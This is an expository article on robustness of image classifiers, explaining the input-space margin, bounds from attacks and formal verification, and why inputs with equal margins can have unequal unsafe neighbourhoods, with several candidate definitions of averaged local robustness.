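# What the distance to the decision boundary leaves out of l_p robustness, and whether local robustness can be averaged over a neighbourhood

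## What does the input-space margin measure?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier's input is a list of pixel values, so each image is a point in a space with one dimension per value. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the space has 3,072 dimensions. The classifier computes a score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. This divides the space into decision regions, each made up of all the inputs that get the same label. The regions meet at the decision boundary.

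In 2013 researchers discovered that the decision boundary of a neural network trained to classify images often lies very close to ordinary photographs. A change too faint for a person to notice can move an image across the boundary and change the label the network assigns. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Robustness here means the ability of a decision to survive small changes to the input. The usual measure of robustness at a single input is the input-space margin, which is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the decision changes.

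### Measuring the size of a change

A distance depends on how the size of a change is measured. Most of the literature uses the l_p norms. The l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l_infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Brightening 100 pixels of a grey image by one level each is a change of l_2 size 10 and l_infinity size 1. Brightening a single pixel by ten levels also has l_2 size 10, but its l_infinity size is 10.

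The epsilon-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within distance epsilon of it. In two dimensions, the l_2 ball is a disc and the l_infinity ball is a square. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, is the l_infinity ball with an epsilon of 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps in either direction.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model epsilon-robust at an input if it makes the same decision everywhere in the epsilon-ball around that input. This definition doesn't use the true label, so a model can be robust at an input it misclassifies. Other definitions do use the true label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines an adversarial example as a point in the ball whose predicted label differs from the true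 one, and treats the norm and the radius as part of the specification. The two conventions agree for inputs that the model classifies correctly.

### The margin as a threshold

Take all the changes that alter the model's decision at a given input, and measure the size of each. The margin is the infimum of these sizes, that is, the largest number that none of them falls below. Ngnawé and colleagues write it in two ways, where δ is a change to the input x:

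margin(x) = inf { ‖δ‖_p : the decision at x + δ differs from the decision at x } = sup { epsilon : the model is epsilon-robust at x }

The definition uses an infimum because there may be no smallest change that alters the decision. The nearest boundary point can be an exact tie between two labels, which the model resolves in favour of the original one. Changes that alter the decision can then have sizes arbitrarily close to the distance to that point, but not equal to it.

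The two expressions are equal. If epsilon is smaller than the margin, no change of size epsilon or less alters the decision, so the model is epsilon-robust. If epsilon is larger than the margin, some change smaller than epsilon alters the decision (otherwise the infimum would be higher), so the model is not epsilon-robust. If epsilon equals the margin, whether the model is epsilon-robust depends on whether the ball includes its surface. Authors differ on this, but it rarely matters in practice.

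An image's margin therefore determines whether it is robust at any given epsilon. An image with an l_infinity margin of 5/255 is robust at 2/255 and 4/255, but not at 6/255 or anything larger. Measuring the margin doesn't require choosing epsilon in advance, but it does require choosing a norm, because a margin in one norm does not determine the margin in another. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) gives a two-dimensional example in which the boundary is a parabola and every data point lies at l_2 distance 1 from it, while the l_1 distances (which add up the changes to all coordinates) and the l_infinity distances vary from point to point.

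The margins of a test set also determine robust accuracy, the figure that most benchmarks report. Robust accuracy at epsilon is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change within the epsilon-ball. It is the number of correctly classified inputs whose margin exceeds epsilon, divided by the total number of test inputs. For example, if a model misclassifies one of five test images and the other four have margins of 2, 5, 9 and 12 steps, its robust accuracy is 60 percent at an epsilon of 4 steps, 40 percent at 8 and 20 percent at 10.

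Plotting this share against epsilon gives a curve, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that evaluations should report the whole curve instead of one point on it. The curves of two models can cross, which reverses their ranking. On CIFAR-10, varying epsilon away from the reference value of RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, moved 17 of their 20 models by at least five places in the l_2 ranking. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, similarly object that two networks can have similar robust accuracy at the chosen epsilon even though many inputs have margins barely above it on one network and well above it on the other. They estimated margins, which they call "critical epsilon" values, for 12 networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For 11 of the 12, the margins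 were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of unusually robust inputs. An image with a large margin on one network tended to have a large margin on the others, but there were exceptions, so the margin depends on both the input and the network.

### Bounds from above and below

All of this assumes that the margin is known. Researchers usually cannot compute it exactly for a deep network, so they work with bounds.

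Upper bounds on the margin come from attacks, which search for a change to the input that alters the decision. If an attack finds such a change of size 0.3, the margin is at most 0.3. A failed attack gives no bound, because the search may have missed a change that works. Minimum-norm attacks try to make the successful change as small as possible, typically by following the gradient of the network's scores towards the boundary and then shrinking the change while it still alters the decision. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces one such attack, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), for the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity norms.

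Different attacks return different distances for the same image, so Scionis and colleagues run several and keep the smallest distance found. In their setup, a single attack may use up to 1,000 passes through the network per image, and the combinations they recommend use between 4,000 and 12,000. More passes can only lower the estimate, which remains an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary.

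On small networks, exact methods can check how close an attack's estimate of the margin is to the true value. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared a well-known attack with the provable optimum and found that its adversarial examples were often within 6.6 to 13 percent of the smallest possible distance. Ngnawé and colleagues had to use a weaker check on their larger networks. They estimated margins with FAB, took the share of correct inputs whose estimate exceeded 8/255, and compared it with the robust accuracy from AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks behind the RobustBench rankings. The mean difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both numbers come from attacks, so the comparison would not reveal a boundary crossing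 that both attacks missed.

Formal verification gives lower bounds on the margin by proving that no point in a ball around the input changes the decision. If a proof succeeds for a radius of 0.1, the margin is at least 0.1. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built an early verifier for networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore in one of two states, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every unit whose state is uncertain. Reluplex avoids splitting on most of these units, but in the worst case it must still split on all of them. One can approximate the margin by running the verifier at different radii, each time halving the interval that contains the margin.

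The margin is hard to compute exactly. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex could take a few hours to verify a single input on a network with 300 hidden units. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Approximating the margin is also hard in the worst case. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true margin in the l_1 norm, where n is the number of units.

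They instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. Where a unit could be either active or inactive, they bound its output above and below with straight lines, then carry the bounds through the network layer by layer. On small networks this ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex and gave lower bounds two to three times smaller than the exact margin. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng et al., 2017) computed exact minimum distances for MNIST networks and found a similar gap. Under the l_infinity norm, the best certified lower bound was less than half the true value, and the gap widened for deeper networks. So where both can be checked against the exact margin, attacks tend to come closer to it than fast certificates do, but only the certificates guarantee that an input is safe.

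Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but the obstacle remains. Bosman and colleagues used modern complete verifiers, which always reach an answer if they run long enough. The team tested several radii in parallel and cancelled any queries that the first result made redundant. This worked for the small MNIST networks, but for some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, it took too much computation to give dependable margins. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of two vision transformers, a type of network now common in image recognition, with two and three layers. They label only about 60 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the task is to verify them at an epsilon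 of 1/255 within 100 seconds per image. The competition also includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of that network's tasks allow only a single pixel to change.

In practice, the margin of an image on a large network is known only to lie between a certified lower bound, which may be very low or unavailable, and the smallest distance at which an attack has succeeded. Most published margins for large networks are distances found by attacks.

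### Beyond the nearest crossing

Even an exact margin measures only the distance to the nearest point where the decision changes. The wrongly labelled region beyond that point may be large or very small.

The unsafe neighbourhood of an input is the part of its epsilon-ball where the model decides differently than at the input. It is empty if the margin exceeds epsilon. If the margin is smaller than epsilon, the margin is the distance from the input to the nearest edge of the unsafe neighbourhood.

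A drawing on paper shows what the margin omits. Part of the paper is white and the rest is grey, and two dots lie in the white region, each exactly one centimetre from the nearest grey. Each dot is the centre of a disc with a radius of two centimetres. Near the first dot, the border is a long straight line, and grey fills about a fifth of the disc. Near the second, the grey region lies outside the disc except for a strip one millimetre wide that ends one centimetre from the dot, so grey covers less than one percent of the disc. The two dots have the same margin, so both are robust when epsilon is below one centimetre and neither is when it is above. Robust accuracy therefore cannot distinguish them at any epsilon.

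An adversary who can choose any change within the disc needs only one grey point, so the two dots are equally vulnerable to such an adversary. Their vulnerability to random disturbances differs greatly. The unsafe share measures this vulnerability as the probability that a random point of the neighbourhood, drawn from a stated distribution, is unsafe. One minus the unsafe share is the model's probabilistic robustness at that input. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares the two views, one based on the worst change in a ball and the other on the probability that a random change leaves the prediction unchanged.

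Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argued that the shortest distance to the decision boundary is not enough to determine how robust a prediction is to disturbances that nobody designs, such as sensor noise and errors in data processing. In one of their drawings, two points are the same distance from a boundary that bends differently around each, and the prediction is more likely to change for one than for the other. In another, one point is much closer to the boundary, but the probability of a changed prediction is the same for both.

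Ngnawé and colleagues concede the same point about their own work. They look for vulnerable inputs with little computation by using the gap between a network's two highest scores as a stand-in for the margin. They note that local robustness can mean either the worst case in the epsilon-ball or an average over it, and they choose the worst case. In their limitations section, they write that the margin "does not give a full view" of l_p robustness, because samples at the same distance from the boundary may have "unequal unsafe neighbourhoods". They add that estimating average local robustness over a given epsilon-neighbourhood "remains an open problem".

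Huang (2026) renews the complaint in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, writing that margins, robust accuracies and certificates each record "only one projection" of a richer structure. He proposes to study how "vulnerable mass" grows as larger changes are allowed. This mass is the share of the data that lies within a given distance of the boundary, so two inputs with equal margins enter it at the same distance, however different their surroundings. Ngnawé and colleagues instead have in mind an average over the surroundings of a single input. In their remark, they do not specify a distribution for this average or make clear whether the open problem is how to define it or how to compute it.

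## Why can two inputs equally far from the boundary have unequal unsafe neighbourhoods?

If an input's margin r is smaller than epsilon, the epsilon-ball has a safe core of radius r. How much of the surrounding shell is unsafe depends on the shape of the decision boundary.

The simplest distribution for measuring the unsafe share is the uniform one, which gives each part of the ball a probability proportional to its volume. Other distributions give different shares, but the uniform one makes the geometry easiest to see.

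### The range of possible unsafe shares

The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. The safe core therefore fills (r/ε)^d of the epsilon-ball, which leads to these limits:

0 < unsafe share ≤ 1 − (r/ε)^d

The unsafe share reaches its upper limit when the boundary lies at distance r from the input in every direction, so that the whole shell is unsafe. It is close to 0 when the unsafe region is a thin spike whose tip lies at distance r. The spike can be arbitrarily thin, but its volume cannot be exactly 0 if the network's scores vary continuously, because if another label has the highest score outright at some point, it also has the highest score in a small region around that point. These limits hold for every l_p norm.

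Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, describe a model whose input is a single number between 0 and 1 and whose decision changes at 0.5. An input of 0.3 has a margin of 0.2, although it could fall to 0 without changing the decision. With an epsilon of 0.3, the ball is the interval from 0 to 0.6, and one sixth of it is unsafe. If the decision also changed at 0.1, the margin would still be 0.2, but one third of the interval would be unsafe, which is the formula's upper limit, 1 − 0.2/0.3. Because a single radius does not show such differences, Li and colleagues certify separate upward and downward limits for each input value.

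An unsafe region can take more shapes in two dimensions than in one. The table gives the unsafe share of a disc of radius ε for six unsafe regions, each starting at distance ε/2 from the centre.

| Unsafe region | Unsafe share of the disc |
|---|---|
| A thin spike | close to 0% |
| A round pocket of radius ε/4 | 6.25% |
| Everything beyond one straight line | 19.6% |
| Everything beyond two parallel lines, one on each side of the input | 39.1% |
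| Everything outside a square centred on the input | 68.2% |
| Everything outside a circle centred on the input | 75% |

These figures come from elementary geometry. The straight line cuts off (arccos(1/2) − √3/4)/π of the disc's area, or 19.6 percent. The square has sides of length ε, so it covers 1/π of the disc and leaves 68.2 percent outside. The circle covers a quarter of the disc and leaves 75 percent outside.

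The range is far wider for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Suppose its margin is 99 percent of epsilon, so that it only just fails to be epsilon-robust. The safe core then fills 0.99^3072 of the ball, or about 4 × 10^−14, and the upper limit on the unsafe share is about 1 − 4 × 10^−14. The core's share is this small because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies very close to its surface. The limit would fall to one half only if the margin were about 99.98 percent of epsilon.

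Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, describe two non-robust points, one with 99 percent of its neighbourhood correctly classified and the other with only 1 percent. The formula allows two CIFAR-10 images to differ this much while both have a margin of 0.99ε. But the formula only shows what is possible, and ordinary boundaries may not come close to either limit.

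### A single flat boundary in l_2

The simplest boundary is a hyperplane, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. In the l_2 norm, a single flat boundary leaves no room for inequality. An l_2 ball looks the same from every direction, so rotating the hyperplane around the input does not change the volume it cuts off. That volume depends only on the hyperplane's distance from the centre. For a given number of dimensions, the unsafe share is therefore a function of r/ε alone:

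unsafe share = ½ I(1 − (r/ε)²; (d + 1)/2, ½)

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which is available in statistical software. With d = 2 and r = ε/2, the formula gives the 19.6 percent in the table.

The unsafe share falls very quickly as the number of dimensions grows. The cap that the hyperplane cuts off fits inside a ball of radius √(ε² − r²), so its share of the volume is at most (1 − (r/ε)²)^(d/2). For r = ε/2 and d = 3,072, this is less than 10^−191. A random change spreads its length over thousands of directions, so very little of it points towards the boundary. Its component in any one direction is approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation of about ε/55. Uniform noise therefore crosses a flat boundary often only if the boundary is very close to the input. The unsafe share is about 29 percent at a margin of ε/100 and 0.28 percent at ε/20.

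If two images have equal l_2 margins and each has only one flat boundary nearby, the unsafe shares of their neighbourhoods must be equal. Any difference in those shares must come from curvature, additional boundaries or separate unsafe pockets.

### Curvature, several boundaries and pockets

A boundary that curves towards the input, like the inside of a bowl, makes more of the neighbourhood unsafe than a flat boundary at the same distance would. One that curves away from the input, like the outside of a ball, makes less of it unsafe.

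In high dimensions, even very slight curvature of the boundary can matter. Take a CIFAR-10 image with an l_2 margin of ε/20, and suppose that the boundary is part of a sphere of radius 28ε, which looks almost flat across the ε-ball. A random change moves the image nearly the full ε parallel to the boundary, and over that distance the boundary curves by about ε²/(2 × 28ε), or ε/56. This is about one standard deviation of the random change in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary bends towards the image, the unsafe share rises from 0.28 percent, its value for a flat boundary, to about 3.7 percent. If it bends away, the share falls to about 0.009 percent. The shares in the two curved cases differ by a factor of more than 400, although the margin is the same.

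A real boundary may bend towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. Random changes move the input a little in every direction, so these effects partly cancel, and the average curvature affects the unsafe share most. Han and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error from treating a curved boundary as flat, for boundaries described by quadratic functions under normally distributed noise. The limit grows with the size of the noise and with the function's largest curvature relative to its slope.

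Boundaries other than the nearest can also greatly increase the unsafe share. A classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries between the label it chose and the alternatives, and the margin is the distance to the nearest. The other eight can be at the same distance or farther away. In the table, replacing one line with two parallel lines doubles the unsafe share without changing the margin.

The angles between boundaries also matter because they determine how much the unsafe regions overlap. Adding up the probabilities of crossing each boundary would count the overlaps more than once. Han and colleagues solve this problem for flat boundaries and Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every pixel. They assign each boundary a normally distributed variable, and the correlations between these variables depend on the angles between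 the boundaries. The probability that the decision stays the same is the probability that no variable exceeds the distance to its boundary divided by σ.

Suppose that nine flat boundaries all lie at distance σ from an input. If they coincide, random noise crosses them 16 percent of the time. If they are all perpendicular to one another, the crossings are independent and the decision stays the same with probability 0.841^9, which leaves an unsafe share of 79 percent. The correlations were strong in the networks that Han and colleagues examined, so the perpendicular case describes those networks poorly. But the example shows that even exact distances to all nine boundaries would not determine the unsafe share.

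Pockets are unsafe regions cut off from the main region of their label. A pocket that lies farther from the input than the nearest boundary does not affect the margin, but its volume inside the epsilon-ball counts towards the unsafe share. An input can therefore have a thin spike that sets its margin and a much larger pocket slightly farther away than the spike's tip. A perfect attack that looks for the smallest successful change will find the spike and not the pocket.

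### Flat boundaries in l_infinity

In the l_infinity norm, two inputs with equal margins can have very different unsafe shares even when every boundary is flat. The l_infinity ball is a cube, and the share of it that a flat boundary cuts off depends on the boundary's direction.

Consider a model that computes the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel, and chooses between two labels according to the sign of the score. If every pixel may change by up to t, the score can change by at most t times the sum of the absolute weights. This happens when each pixel moves by t in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. The smallest t that brings the score to zero is the margin:

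margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

The denominator is this sum, the l_1 norm of w. Ngnawé and colleagues give the general formula, in which each norm for measuring changes is paired with a "dual" norm for measuring weights. They use it to measure the distance from a network's internal features to its flat final boundaries.

Suppose an image has a margin of ε/2 on two such models. The first model uses only one pixel. A random point in the cube changes this pixel by an amount uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, and the decision changes if the pixel moves more than ε/2 in the harmful direction. This is one quarter of the range, so the unsafe share is 25 percent.

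The second model gives all 3,072 pixel values the same weight, so the decision changes only if their average change exceeds ε/2 in the harmful direction. This practically never happens, because random increases and decreases almost cancel out across so many values. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent bounded numbers differs greatly from its expected value, gives a probability of at most exp(−d/8) for d pixel values. For d = 3,072, this is exp(−384), which is less than 10^−166. The true probability is even smaller, because the inequality is not tight here.

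The share falls quickly between these extremes, from 12.5 percent with equal weights on two pixels to about 0.25 percent with equal weights on ten.

The two models are equally vulnerable by l_infinity margin because an adversary can move all the pixels in harmful directions at once. Random noise doesn't coordinate the pixels in this way, so its effect depends on the Euclidean distance to each boundary. The one-pixel boundary is ε/2 from the image, and the all-pixel boundary is about 28ε away. Uniform noise in the cube has a standard deviation of about 0.58ε in every direction, so the first boundary is less than one standard deviation away and the second is about 48 standard deviations away. Two inputs to the same network can also differ in this way if the network relies on a few pixels near one input and on many near the other.

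### Boundary shapes around real images

Unequal unsafe neighbourhoods are geometrically possible, but only measurements can show whether trained networks have them. Early measurements addressed the related question of whether adversarial examples are isolated points or parts of large regions. Researchers disagreed about this in the years after they discovered adversarial examples.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested this with random noise. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: two that recognised MNIST digits, and OverFeat, a 2013 network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They then added noise to both the original and the adversarial images, drawing 100 random versions at each noise level, and measured how often the decision changed. Because they scaled the noise to the size of the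 change that the attack had needed for each image, the experiment is an early approximation to a comparison at equal margins.

Some images lost their label at low noise levels, while others kept it under the strongest noise in the experiment. In almost every ImageNet experiment with noise about as large as the attack's change, either all 100 noisy versions kept the label or all of them lost it. Intermediate results were more common on MNIST. Original images were much more stable than adversarial ones, but the noise often had to be considerably stronger than the attack's change before every noisy version of an adversarial image lost the adversarial label. Tabacof and Valle concluded that many adversarial images lie in fairly dense regions.

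The scaling is flawed here because the attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. The size of its change was the distance to that label's region, which could be larger than the margin. Some of the variation between images may come from other labels being closer.

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) moved from each image in many random directions (1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1,568 for MNIST) and recorded where the decision first changed and which label the network chose there. Around adversarial images from an attack that stopped just past the boundary, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original label. If the boundary there were flat, only about half of the directions would. This suggests that the wrongly labelled region was narrow near its tip, as it is when the boundary bends away from the original image.

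The same measurements show that distances in random directions can shrink while the margin grows. He and colleagues compared normally trained networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images that an attack has altered. On MNIST, the smallest changes their attack found grew with adversarial training from an average of 0.073 to 0.088, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. But the boundaries moved closer to the original images in random directions, which made the network less robust to random changes. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of distance increased.

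These data cannot show how much images with equal margins differ. He et al. plotted the smallest and median distances for each image but sorted the two sets separately, so readers cannot match an image's smallest distance to its own median. The smallest distance over 1,000 random directions is also a poor estimate of the margin. For a single flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, it would typically be about 17 times too large, because none of the directions would point straight at the boundary.

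Another problem is that the directions may have covered the neighbourhood unevenly. Altered pixel values must stay within the valid range, and clipping them to that range changes the direction of the step. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, repeated the clipping for 100 MNIST images and found that no two of the supposedly perpendicular directions were still perpendicular afterwards.

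Paiton and colleagues chose their directions differently. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the decision while keeping all pixel values in range, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50. They then measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions within the 50-dimensional space that these changes span.

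The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. A single flat boundary can't easily explain this, because a step perpendicular to the shortest path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. The boundary must be curved, or there must be several, unless the search missed the shortest path by enough to tilt the later directions towards the boundary. The team did find several labels near most images. They also argue that their results contradict two older explanations of adversarial examples, that they are isolated points or that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary.

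They measured curvature for 50 of the images. Curvature is undefined at the kinks of a ReLU network's boundary and zero elsewhere, so they trained networks with smooth units. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. On the normally trained network, the average curvature tended to be away from the image, which fits the narrow tips that He and colleagues' results suggest. By the calculation for curved boundaries, the unsafe share would then be smaller than it would be for a flat boundary at the same margin. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, so the margin may predict the unsafe share better on adversarially trained networks, at least in l_2.

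A large unsafe region within 50 dimensions can be a negligible part of the full neighbourhood. A random change in all 3,072 dimensions has only about 13 percent of its length in any fixed 50-dimensional subspace. Paiton and colleagues also excluded boundary points outside the valid pixel range. On the normally trained network, this removed up to 60 percent of the sampled directions, so the reported distances don't come from a representative sample of directions.

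Another approach measures how much boundary a region contains. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) draw random points and use a fast attack to estimate what fraction lie within a very small distance of the boundary. This fraction is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface area. In their experiments with convolutional networks, the more accurate networks had smaller boundaries. The method could in principle compare two neighbourhoods, but Burfitt and colleagues used it to compare whole networks. Surface area also differs from the unsafe share, since a thin sheet of unsafe points has a lot of surface and very little volume.

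The accuracy figures that Paiton and colleagues report for each of their first ten directions come closest to a comparison at equal margins. They imply that, on the normally trained network, 46 of the 100 images had a boundary within an l_2 distance of 0.1 in the first direction, and 12 had one that close in the tenth. On the adversarially trained network, 28 images had a boundary within 0.5 in the first direction and 7 did in the second. So images that all fail the same robustness test can differ in how many independent directions lead to failure. Some of this difference may reflect unequal margins, since an image with a margin of 0.02 and one with a margin of 0.09 both fail at 0.1. None of these studies selected images with the same margin and exposed them to the same noise, which would be a direct test.

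## What exactly would be averaged?

Testing directly whether inputs with equal margins have unequal neighbourhoods requires defining the average, and "average local robustness" can mean at least four things. Let c(x) be the label the model gives an input x, m(x) the margin at x, and y the true label. Let δ be a random change drawn from a stated distribution on the epsilon-ball, so that x + δ is a random neighbour of x. Let L be a loss, which is high when the model gives the true label a low probability.

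The table shows the four averages for the one-number model described earlier, with an input of 0.3, an epsilon of 0.3 and uniform noise. The margin is 0.2 whether the decision changes only at 0.5 or also at 0.1.

| Average over the neighbours | Formula | Decision changes at 0.5 | Decision changes at 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic robustness | P[c(x + δ) = c(x)] | 83% | 67% |
| Mean loss | E[L(x + δ, y)] | depends on the scores | depends on the scores |
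| Mean margin of the neighbours | E[m(x + δ)] | 0.217 | 0.083 |
| Share of neighbours that are ε′-robust, for ε′ = 0.1 | P[m(x + δ) > ε′] | 67% | 33% |

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random neighbour receives the same decision as the original input. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) estimates its complement, the probability that a network violates a stated property when its inputs follow a given distribution. This probability measures how often the property fails, whereas a formal verifier that finds a violation reports only that it fails.

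The mean loss depends on the model's probabilities as well as its labels, so it can rank inputs differently from the fraction of neighbours misclassified. Suppose the model gives the true label of one image a probability of 0.6 at every neighbour. For a second image, the probability is 0.99 at nine neighbours in ten and 0.01 at the tenth. With the usual logarithmic loss, the first image has a mean loss of 0.51 and the second 0.47. The second image has the lower loss, although the model misclassifies a tenth of its neighbours and none of the first image's. Doubling all of a network's scores would also change the loss without changing any decisions.

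Training methods use the mean loss because it changes smoothly with the network's weights, while a count of wrong labels changes in jumps. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks methods for training networks to withstand random noise. One of them, corruption training, minimises the loss on randomly perturbed images.

The share of ε′-robust neighbours is useful only if those neighbours must also keep the original decision. Otherwise, a neighbour deep inside the wrong region counts as robust because its own margin is large. With this condition, the share equals the probabilistic robustness that the input would have if the unsafe region grew by ε′ in every direction. It measures resistance to an adversary who changes the input by up to ε′ after noise has already moved it. This can be much stricter than probabilistic robustness. If a CIFAR-10 image lies at l_2 distance ε/20 from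 a single flat boundary, 99.7 percent of its neighbours keep the decision under uniform noise, but only half do so with a margin above ε/20. Computing the share also requires a margin for every sampled neighbour.

Ngnawé and colleagues most likely mean probabilistic robustness, because their remark is about unsafe neighbourhoods. The works they cite for other notions of local robustness include one by Han and colleagues and *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* by Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020). Both measure the fraction of an input's neighbours that the model classifies consistently or correctly.

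### Averages over a dataset

A different average, with a confusingly similar name, is the mean margin over a dataset of n inputs:

(1/n) Σ m(xᵢ)

This averages over inputs and uses only each input's distance to the decision boundary, so it cannot fill the gap that Ngnawé and colleagues describe.

The mean margin over a dataset is useful for other questions. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. During training, the smallest margin in the dataset kept growing while the average margin kept shrinking, even after the classifier had stopped making errors on the training images. Training was moving the boundary away from the hardest images and closer to most of the others. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, object that the mean margin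 depends heavily on which images the test set contains, since hard images naturally lie near a boundary. They propose dividing each margin by a function of the image's loss to correct for the image's difficulty.

Researchers also average the other local quantities over a dataset. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) averages a loss over the inputs and the random changes to them, which extends the approach of Webb and colleagues from single inputs to a whole network. Robust accuracy is a dataset average too. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that each certificate is a proof about one input, while the share of inputs that receive one is a probability over the data. That share resembles the share of ε′-robust neighbours, but it is taken over the whole data distribution instead of one input's neighbourhood.

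The term "probabilistic robustness" is ambiguous. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use it for a network that is robust with at least a given probability over its input distribution. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists two different definitions under that name.

A dataset average can also hide differences between inputs. In PRBench, a normally trained CIFAR-10 network kept the correct label for an average of 97.6 percent of the noisy versions of each image that it classified correctly without noise. The noise was uniform, up to 0.03 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For about 90 percent of these images, the network misclassified at most 1 percent of the noisy versions, but for about 5 percent of the images, it misclassified more than 10 percent.

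### The model's own decision or the true label

Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog. When random noise is added, its output is "dog" 90 percent of the time, "cat" 8 percent and something else 2 percent. Han and colleagues count agreement with the model's decision on the original photograph, so the probabilistic robustness is 90 percent. The formula in PRBench counts agreement with the true label, which gives 8 percent.

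The conflict arises only for misclassified images, and Zhang and colleagues avoid it by leaving those images out of their averages. They argue that keeping a wrong answer under noise, which they call being "robustly wrong", is not meaningful robustness. They report that the code for an earlier training method seems to have included such images when calculating a similar score, and that they corrected this in their own experiments.

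Leaving out misclassified images also affects comparisons between networks. At a noise level of 0.03, the normally trained network in PRBench scores 97.6 percent and an adversarially trained one scores 99.6 percent, so noise is less likely to overturn the adversarially trained network's correct answers. But that network classifies only 83.8 percent of the original images correctly, compared with 94.9 percent for the normally trained one. If misclassified images counted as zero, the normally trained network would score higher, at about 92.6 percent compared with 83.5 percent.

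The same choice arises for the margin of a misclassified input. Giraudon and colleagues set it to zero, Wu and Yu make it negative, and Ngnawé and colleagues use the ordinary positive distance.

The better convention depends on the purpose. Ngnawé and colleagues want to flag fragile decisions while a model is in use, when nobody knows the true label, so they must use the model's own decision. The true label is more useful for studying errors. In *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) measure the share of a ball that the model gives the true label, and they suggest applying this to misclassified inputs to see how bad the surrounding region is. A low share means that the model is wrong almost everywhere nearby rather than making an isolated error.

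### Why the mean margin adds little

One way to average the margin is to take its mean over an input's neighbours. Moving an input by a distance t changes its margin by at most t, so the mean over neighbours within distance t differs from the input's own margin by at most t.

To prove this, let x and x′ be two inputs at distance t. If the model gives them the same label, then any point with a different label within distance s of x′ is also within s + t of x, by the triangle inequality. So m(x) is at most m(x′) + t, and by the same argument m(x′) is at most m(x) + t. If the labels differ, moving from either input to the other changes the decision, so both margins lie between 0 and t. In either case the margins differ by at most t.

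Averaging over the neighbourhood gives

|E[m(x + δ)] − m(x)| ≤ E‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This limit holds for every network, every norm and every distribution on the ball. It is loose if the margin is much smaller than epsilon, because the mean could then be anywhere from almost zero to slightly more than epsilon. For simple boundaries, though, the mean differs from the margin by far less than the limit.

The signed margin is the distance to the edge of the original label's region, counted as positive inside the region and negative outside. If the boundary is flat, the signed margin at x + δ is m(x) + a·δ, where a is a fixed vector. When δ and −δ are equally likely, a·δ averages to zero, so the mean signed margin equals the margin at the centre. The two l_infinity models described earlier, one using a single pixel and the other all 3,072 pixel values, therefore both have a mean signed margin of ε/2, even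 though their unsafe shares are 25 percent and less than 10^−166, respectively.

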